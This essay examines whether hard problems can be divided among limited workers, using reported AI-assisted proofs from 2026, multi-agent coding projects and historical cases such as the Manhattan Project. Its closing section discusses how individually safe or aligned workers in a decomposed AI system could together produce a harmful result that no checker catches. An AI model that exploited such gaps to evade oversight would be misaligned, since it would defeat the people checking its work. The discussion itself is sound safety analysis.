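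A human proof that appeared on the same day shows how much the formal language helped with checking. Mathematicians were still working through its 940 pages days after computers had finished checking the 17 million lines. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil had posted the proof, an unfinished draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people were reporting problems that AI models had identified in it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doubted that Masullo's proof would work but didn't put much weight on these reports, since ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

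So in this case checking split completely into mechanical steps, once people had agreed on the statement.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Much less is known about the discovery. The main source is Alpöge's statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Mathematicians test for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial,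 but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge and Claude first worked in what Alpöge calls a "toy setting", where they could combine two quite different ideas. One of the ideas was new, and gave a very simple proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis. Alpöge then guided the work to a situation in the real problem that resembled the toy one. This led them to consider chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would play the role of one repetition of a zero.

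Claude then proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *X*, so a count up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and wrote that there had been tens of such moments. He said that Claude had "far outpaced" him by the end.

His timeline covers only 41 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about what he calls the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November, when it ends with the generalised hypothesis. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose reporting Torres summarises, describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Both accounts can be right, because Alpöge had been working with Claude on other problems since at least the summer.

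Claude had also tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but it did improve a known bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic reported that Claude then had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, prove the finding again from scratch, and download 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before. All of these subtasks checked a discovery that Claude had already made. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

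No comparable details have come out about the November proof. The passages Mowshowitz quotes and the news reports don't give the number of agents, the way they divided the work, the amount of the problem each one saw, or the total cost. Many agents probably wrote the Lean code in parallel, since there are so many modules. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But agents could have divided up the writing even if a single solver had found the whole argument.

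Alpöge describes an expert and a very capable model taking turns leading the work, both with the whole problem in view. Persiflage was unsure how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed.

Claude's best-known suggestion gives modest support to the critics' complaint about choosing the split. A defender of small pieces could point out that the suggestion fits on one line, and Alpöge himself wondered what else the length could have been. But a coordinator would have had to think of replacing repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts before asking a worker how long the chain should be. The support is only modest because Alpöge picked this example for its effect on other mathematicians and nobody has published the failed attempts.

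### Whether it took a new idea

In a March 2026 interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Terence Tao said mathematicians prized the problem because they were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. In October, he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later.

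Forecasters did little better. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. Such judgements did badly in 2026, which is a reason to be less sure that a problem is beyond a certain kind of solver, including a tree of limited workers.

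In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador concludes that the problem didn't need a deep new insight. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In Zador's view, the search is the hard part, and an AI that has read the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

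With Claude's help, he mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. They were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's proof on fluid flow, and three that people had found, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of any. When one of its steps used another, the two were in different fields 29 per cent of the time, which was also the highest share.

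The map is good evidence that the proof is broad, but it has limitations. A program sorted each file into a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician. He also mapped the original proof rather than the much shorter version, which might look different.

Breadth doesn't show that Claude found the proof by brute force, though. If there had been only two options for each of the 1,484,729 definitions and results, the number of possible paths would have about 447,000 digits. No computer can search more than a tiny fraction of them, so something had to pick out the promising ones. Much of what people call insight may be the ability to do that. Deep Blue could judge a chess position partly by counting pieces, but nobody has an equally simple way to score an unfinished proof. Alpöge's guidance doesn't fit the comparison with Deep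 Blue well either.

Number theorists have only begun to study the proof. Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectured links between number theory and other areas. Williams reported that the proof was still too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

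Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao may still have been right in March, because he had also allowed for a new connection. Using a chain of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros looks like one. If so, the problem did need a deep idea, and the surprise was that an AI could supply so much of it. If brute force had been enough, factored cognition might have managed the same search with a very large number of weak workers. A connection between distant subjects is harder for them to find, since somebody has to know both subjects and see why they belong together.

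### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. A simple equation shows how this can happen. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and always increases at the rate *v*<sup>2</sup>, then after *t* seconds it is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one second. In a real fluid, friction opposes such growth.

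On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that blowup can occur. The flow in the proof contains a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out. Zador notes that an outside force pushes the fluid.

About 10,000 agents worked on the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They ran on an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported, and the company put the cost in the millions of dollars. According to OpenAI's figures, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing around 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the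 proof in Lean and verify it.

Among the proofs of 2026, OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof looks most like Christiano's idea of replacing insight with a large search. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to combine promising ideas, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours equals about 100 years of work by a single agent. If most of them contributed something, a large part of the search must have been split effectively among them.

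But each agent was a capable system. Each was a copy of a model more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and if the agents shared the writing equally, each produced about 13 million tokens, as much text as roughly a hundred novels. The published figures don't show how narrow the agents' tasks were, or whether a few agents did nearly all the useful work. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a single agent given the same budget.

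The search may also have started with a hint. OpenAI said it began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that the company had learned which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. Agents that know which method works have far less to search, so the dispute affects how much we can learn about discovery from the 88 hours.

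In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. Tao said experts had expected their strategy to work. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its pattern on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The second step is like proving that 2 has a square root between 1.414 and 1.415 by checking that 1.414<sup>2</sup> is less than 2 and 1.415<sup>2</sup> is more. Here the main split, into a numerical part and a proof that the approximation is good enough, was known before the AI systems started. Alpöge and Buckmaster also worked with Matei Coiculescu to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Tao wrote that both proofs involved heavy use of AI.

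### One prompt for each problem

OpenAI's release of 6 October is the clearest evidence about single agents. Most of its results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Kakaes counted 377 results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, and reported that OpenAI considered 63 per cent of the 372 fully solved.

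The results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof used at least 6,500 times as many. So one agent, working for about an afternoon on each question, could settle hundreds that specialists had left open, without anyone splitting them up for it. The agent may well have broken each problem into steps, but it was an integrated solver. It also failed on about nine problems in ten, and nobody has reported whether a team would have solved more of them.

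OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. That makes it hard to tell how much the wording of the prompts helped, or how the model reached its ideas.

The most important result, a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure. With this bound, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to 10<sup>16</sup> could be roughly 100 trillion, compared with a few hundred million under the full Riemann hypothesis (RH). Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Experts had not thought that the problem could be split at this bound. So when people look for a way to split a problem and can't find one, one may still exist, although finding this one took a very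 strong solver.

Some of the October papers also rely on others from the same release. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That 62-page proof depends on two of the other new results, so a mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

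| Result | Who or what found it | Known division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (September) | About 10,000 agents using an unreleased OpenAI model | Agents tried different approaches and shared findings |
| Most of OpenAI's October results | One agent for each problem | None |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force (November) | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI | Numerical approximation, then a proof that an exact solution is nearby |
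| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge and an internal Claude model | Alpöge chose the setting, and Claude supplied many of the later ideas |

There is no sign that limited systems found any of these proofs. In each case, people used some of the most capable models available and apparently let them see the whole problem. This fits the view that hard discoveries need an integrated solver, but it is not a strong test of that view. The companies wanted results quickly and had no reason to restrict their models, so nobody knows what a large tree of restricted workers would have achieved with the same budget.

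### Checked but not understood

Tao listed the three November results in order of how "digested" they were. The Euler proof came first because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes paper came second because it was technically readable and had a clear strategy, but still needed work to become a professionally written proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results came with Lean proofs, so the order reflects how well people understood them.

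Many mathematicians care more about this than about the answer. Two months earlier, Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His argument is partly practical, since people who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong questions and so can't just send mathematicians a list and wait for the answers. If he is right, a coordinator who receives only checked results will have trouble choosing the next subtasks, even if those results are reliable.

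Claude's August result gives some support to Cohn. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, confirmed the result with a more intuitive argument and then went further than Claude. In Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*, he compares the AI to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, while people dig slowly because they want to know how it got there. But Lamzouri started from Claude's result, so the result was useful to him before he had a satisfying explanation for it.

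A theorem can also be useful to people who never understand its proof. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis (RH), and they can now drop that assumption. Another mathematician complained that it was outrageous to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage rejected the complaint, arguing that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that a proof can now exist without that understanding, and "the work on RH can begin".

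That work has started with a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, which Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical terms. It proves none of the 13 outright, but mathematicians who want to understand the argument can now study them one at a time.

Explanations like this need their own checking, because Lean checks only the formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, an attempted proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The attempt wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead of (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). When a user asked a chatbot to turn this faulty argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a proof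 with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would believe that the expression equals −1 when *x* is 0, but it equals 1.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs in both its form and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem is not in doubt because Lean checked a complete proof of it. But that check does not guarantee that the paper's explanation of why fluids blow up is sound.

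The same gap can affect the statement of a theorem, where it does more damage. Experts had agreed on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. But OpenAI's October release included Lean proofs for more than 150 problems, and four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that people had still not run his tests on many of the results. A computer can check a million proof steps in an hour, but a person who knows the subject still has to read each formal statement and decide whether it matches the original question.

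## Divided work in engineering and large science projects

Engineers rarely have anything like Lean to check whether all the parts of a project fit together. They have still built very large things by dividing the work, often among thousands of people who knew little about one another's parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why this can work.

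### Two watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone, and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a unit that holds by itself, joins ten of those units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

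Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which he will manage about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes a unit of ten about 90 per cent of the time. On average, Tempus adds 2.3 million parts to complete one watch, while Hora builds his 111 units with about 1,170 additions, including repeats. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long, though Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000. Small pieces helped in the Towers of Hanoi experiment for much the same reason.

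Herbert Simon's watchmaker parable assumes that a watch can be built from stable units, and that Hora, the successful watchmaker, knows what they are. A stone arch has no such units, because it stands up only once the last stone is in place. Builders support the stones with a wooden frame until then, but someone has to come up with the idea of using a frame.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each unit and only weakly between units. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take days. You can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature an hour from now, but to predict it for next week you need to know their average temperatures, though not the temperature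 of each cubicle in them. Similarly, people working on separate parts of a project can ignore each other for a while, but the weak connections between the parts matter more as the project goes on.

A search also becomes far easier if you can tell when one part of the answer is right. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar would need about 50 billion billion tries on average to open it. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, he would need about 500.

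In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes opening his colleagues' filing cabinets during the Second World War by a method close to splitting a problem into small, checkable pieces. Each lock had three numbers and tolerated small errors, so there were 20 values to try for each number, or 8,000 combinations, which would have taken him eight hours. But he found that he could work out the last two numbers by turning the dial while the drawer was open, which left only 20 combinations to try. This method required the owner to have already opened the cabinet, and comparable clues to a hard research problem are often unavailable until somebody has solved it.

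### Where to cut

Engineers usually have to choose the units themselves. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of splitting a program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of a text to the end until it has every version, then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. For example, "safe pieces fail" also gives "pieces fail safe" and "fail safe pieces".

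Most programmers would split this program by steps, so that one module reads the lines, another rotates them, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them. All four modules then use the same tables in memory, so if somebody later decides to store the text differently, every module has to change. The programmers also have to agree on the exact layout of the tables before they can work separately, and Parnas expected reaching that agreement to be a major part of the job.

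In the split he preferred, one module stores the lines, and the other modules don't depend on how it does so. They can only request information from it, such as the third letter of the second word in line five. If the storage method changes, only that module has to change. Each of the other modules likewise hides a decision that the rest of the program doesn't depend on.

This is very close to a self-contained subtask, but whoever chooses the split has to foresee which decisions are likely to change. Parnas listed five such decisions for this program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two, and still made a mistake. He specified the order of the rotated lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out a simpler design that produced the lines already sorted. His evidence was limited, since he had tried the better split mainly in student projects.

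Frederick Brooks managed a large software project, IBM's development of the OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He is best known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this was an oversimplification. Suppose three programmers have a month of work left and get three new colleagues. If each programmer spends the month teaching one newcomer, no work gets done, and the six of them then need another two weeks, so they finish two weeks later than the original three would have. With a year of work left, adding the newcomers would save five months, even after the month of teaching. Brooks also pointed out that larger groups have more to discuss, since five people form ten pairs and fifty form 1,225.

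Brooks thought the most important quality of a system's design was conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole design follows one consistent set of ideas. He believed such a design had to come from one person, or a very few who agreed with each other, but that a much larger group could then build it. Critics of factored cognition make nearly the same claim about the coordinator.

Brooks and Parnas disagreed about how much programmers should know about the whole system. On OS/360, every programmer received documents about all of it. Brooks wrote in 1975 that hiding most of this from them, as Parnas recommended, would work only if someone defined the interfaces, the points where modules meet, completely and precisely. He called relying on that "a recipe for disaster". Twenty years later, he wrote that Parnas had been right. Even in 1975, though, they agreed that the difficulty was getting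 the interfaces right. Programmers can work well without seeing the whole system if the interfaces are good, but if an interface is wrong, people who see only their own module are unlikely to notice.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what their own job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the project separated uranium-235, which can be used in a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Young women operated many of the machines by watching dials and turning knobs, without knowing what the machines were for.

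This worked very well. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw Oak Ridge, recalled that these women won a production race against a group of scientists with doctorates. He thought the scientists lost because they kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they discuss the work openly with each other, and held a weekly meeting for the scientific staff. This mattered partly because a discovery in one group could change everybody else's work. In 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group found that plutonium from a reactor released too many stray neutrons for a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart too early. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which used explosives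 to squeeze the plutonium, while the women operating the controls at Oak Ridge could continue the same work as before.

People who moved between groups could also pass on ideas. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman went to Chicago and asked each group there to explain a problem to him. One group had been working on a problem for three months, and an approach he suggested solved it in half an hour.

Separating the two sites caused problems. Los Alamos sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but Feynman says the staff there never got the measurements right. The Army wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos, but Segrè eventually visited Oak Ridge and found that the workers were also unaware of a serious danger.

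Scientists at Los Alamos needed to know how much energy an atomic bomb would release, and planned to use IBM machines that sorted, added and multiplied numbers on punched cards. Before the machines arrived, they tested the method with women using mechanical calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and a third only cubed numbers. Each passed her result to the next on a card. According to Richard Feynman, this was much faster than having each person do every step, and as fast as the IBM machines were expected to be.

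The Army then sent young men with engineering ability to run the machines, but nobody told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain what the work was for. The group then finished nine problems in three months, nine times its earlier rate. Feynman attributed the speedup to the explanation, writing that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

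The explanation probably did not account for the whole speedup. Feynman's predecessor had stopped supervising the group because he was too busy playing with the machines. The group also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Feynman published his account three decades later, and its numbers don't quite agree, since he has a colleague say that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, which would be about six times the earlier rate.

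The method the men invented for correcting errors is better evidence. Near the end of the war, they had only a few weeks to run the calculation for the actual design. A mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then spread slowly through the deck. Instead of starting again, they ran about ten cards around the mistake separately. This smaller deck went through the machines faster, so it caught up with the full deck of 50 and they could replace the spoiled cards. People who didn't know what the numbers meant probably wouldn't have known that this was safe.

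The same calculation went faster both when people did narrower tasks and when they understood more. Narrow tasks were enough to carry out a method that Feynman's colleagues had already worked out, but improving the method took people who knew what it was for.

### A compiler built by sixteen agents

In 2026, software companies began to publish detailed accounts of large programs built by teams of AI agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build Linux, a widely used operating system.

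No agent was in charge. Each chose a task, usually the next obvious one, and claimed it by writing a short file that the others could see. It then did the work, combined its changes with the others' and started again with no memory of what it had done. The agents kept notes for whoever came next, like the players in Ought's relay.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. While hundreds of tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different one. But building the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They achieved no more than one agent would have.

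Carlini split the task by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, an agent could narrow the selection down, much as Bob narrowed down Alice's false count of primes. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to test for those too.

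The agents did nearly all the programming, but a person who understood the whole situation worked out how to divide it. His solution also required a working compiler to compare theirs with, and someone building a new kind of program would have no equivalent.

Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining problems but did not fully succeed. For example, the code for one early stage of starting Linux had to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it used GCC for that stage instead. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers. Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that design would matter more as AI took over writing code.

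### Planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a similar arrangement with many more agents and had worse results. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents with equal status failed to release the tasks they had claimed, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. A better way of claiming tasks fixed this, but the agents still made small, safe changes and left the difficult parts to others.

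Cursor divided its AI agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them without communicating with each other. Hundreds of these agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor later said that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

Lin (July 2026) compared this system with an improved one in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both had to build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or to SQLite's code. Cursor scored the results on a large set of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know this set existed.

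The old system's biggest failure was what Lin calls "split-brain design", in which two planners who didn't know about each other built the same thing in different ways. This is a loss of conceptual integrity in Brooks's sense. In the new system, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, agents recorded their design decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to link to it. Another agent with no stake in the outcome settled conflicts between workers' changes. The effect was large when both systems used the same model, Grok 4.5:

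| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | Under two hours, then paused | Four hours |
| Conflicting changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components | 54, including three for the same database language | 9 |

The new system passed 80 per cent of the tests after four hours and later passed all of them. So better coordination can make a large difference even if the agents are no more capable. This is encouraging for people who think early experiments with factored cognition failed for lack of practice.

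But passing every test doesn't guarantee a good design. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the old and new systems both eventually passed all the tests, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one needed 9,908. The tests checked what the program did, so they didn't measure this difference in length.

Cursor also tried pairing expensive models as planners with a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as the worker. The cheapest combination cost $1,339. The workers produced most of the text but accounted for only $411 of that cost. Lin concluded that only a few parts of a large task, such as choosing the original split and making design decisions, need the best models. This supports both the critics' view that the coordinator does the hardest thinking and the hope that weaker systems can do most of the remaining work.

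But a cheap worker model isn't necessarily weak. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 performs about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, which cost far more to run. SQLite's code was also probably in the models' training data, since anyone can download it. Cursor also had two of the expensive models each do the whole job alone, at about four and fifteen times the cost of the cheapest team. Unlike the controlled comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the experiment can't show whether a team does better work than a single agent, because Cursor graded the solo runs only informally.

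### Translating half a million lines

Translating an existing program is easier to divide than designing a new one. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the files at the same time, and the whole project took 11 days.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a rulebook. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which programmers must state explicitly in the new language. Sumner tried the rules on three files before starting on the rest. Even so, the agents began undoing each other's work within about two minutes, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this.

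Two further agents reviewed each translated file. They saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the translator's code handed a block of memory to another program to close, then freed it before that program had finished with it. The code looked plausible and compiled, but a reviewer noticed the problem. This is good evidence that a reviewer with a narrow view can find subtle errors, at least when they are visible in a single file.

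Anthropic, which owns Bun, reports that thousands of other errors, in how the components referred to one another, appeared only when Sumner compiled everything together. The old language had allowed components to depend on each other in circles, so he had to set rules for which of these links to remove and where to move the boundaries between components. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks, all passed before the new version replaced the old one. Users and developers still found 19 new faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

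Anthropic explains that such projects suit teams of agents because there are thousands of files to work on at once, the old code shows what each one should do, and tests can check whether the translation is right. These conditions are almost ideal for factored cognition, and they exist because people had already designed the program. When a project lacked some of these conditions, a coordinator had to learn more by trial and error. Mike Krieger, who moved another program to a new language and planned to redesign it along the way, ran the entire translation three times. He discarded the first two results and kept only what he had learned from them about the rules.

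People have also used agents to build new products. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a program that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any of the code by hand. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on a talk about ChatGPT's advertising system, another OpenAI product, which agents built with several layers of tests. The speaker described engineers as managers of agents and warned about messy code and unsafe actions. In both projects, people kept the role that Brooks gave to the designer.

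### Small teams and disruptive papers

If new ideas need one mind, small teams should produce more of them than large ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tested a similar prediction in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using data on more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software.

A citation score measured how far each paper replaced the work it was based on. Some later papers cite the paper but none of its references, which suggests that it made a fresh start. Others cite both the paper and its references, which suggests that it developed existing ideas. The score is the number of papers in the first group minus the number in the second, divided by the number of later papers that cite the original, its references or both. If 60 papers cite only the original, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 −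 20)/100, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that scores fell steadily as teams grew. The typical paper with fifty authors ranked about 70 percentiles below the typical paper with one. Differences between the people who work in small and large teams don't explain most of this drop, since the same person's papers also tended to score lower when they had more co-authors.

An important paper can have a low score. In 1995, physicists created a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, and some of them later won a Nobel Prize for it. Their paper scores well below zero because people who cite it often cite the original prediction too.

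The measure has also attracted serious criticism. The more references a paper lists, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score whether or not its ideas are new. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the growth of reference lists had distorted the results. In their analysis, the effect of team size was very small, and scores rose with team size once a paper had eight or more authors. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if a database fails to record a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

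Even a perfect measure of novelty would be only indirect evidence about whether hard problems can be split. A small team may take on riskier questions because it has less money to lose, and counting authors doesn't show how they divided the work. The first Polymath project published its proof under the single pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath, so a database that counts names would probably record one author.

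## Whether safe pieces add up to a safe whole

A team can divide a project well and still produce something terrible. The women at Oak Ridge turned knobs to keep dials in the right place, and the uranium they separated went into the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. An inspector who examined each woman's work would have found nothing dangerous in it, because the danger was in the overall plan, which only the people above them knew.

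People who call a piece of work safe may mean that the worker is too weak to do harm, that the worker is aligned, or that somebody has checked the output. None of these properties automatically carries over to the whole.

A weak worker can do little alone, like any single part of a computer, but enough of Turing's clerks together could run any program very slowly, including a dangerous AI. An aligned worker will refuse a task he recognises as harmful, but he may not recognise the harm when he sees only a small part of the task. A check covers only what the checker looks for. In the count of sums, Hugh's total was wrong even though every answer behind it was correct. Requests that look harmless can also combine into a harmful result, whether or not anyone intends it.

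### Good intentions in a large bureaucracy

Christiano once described to Yudkowsky how a large tree might work before a model learned to imitate it. People who each lived for one day would pass messages to one another, and none of them would understand the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's room, which may understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Similarly, every worker in a tree could mean well while the tree produces a result none of them would want.

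His reason is that people can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. Suppose a worker is asked "Which of these 500 people live alone?" The answer could help a charity visit them or a burglar choose a house. The worker may be free to refuse, but she can't tell from the question whether she should. This is awkward for factored cognition. A self-contained subtask is easy to delegate because the worker doesn't need to know its purpose, but without knowing the purpose she can't use her good intentions to protect anyone.

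Christiano replied that his case had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, a system becomes misaligned only when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them to make them more capable without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat.

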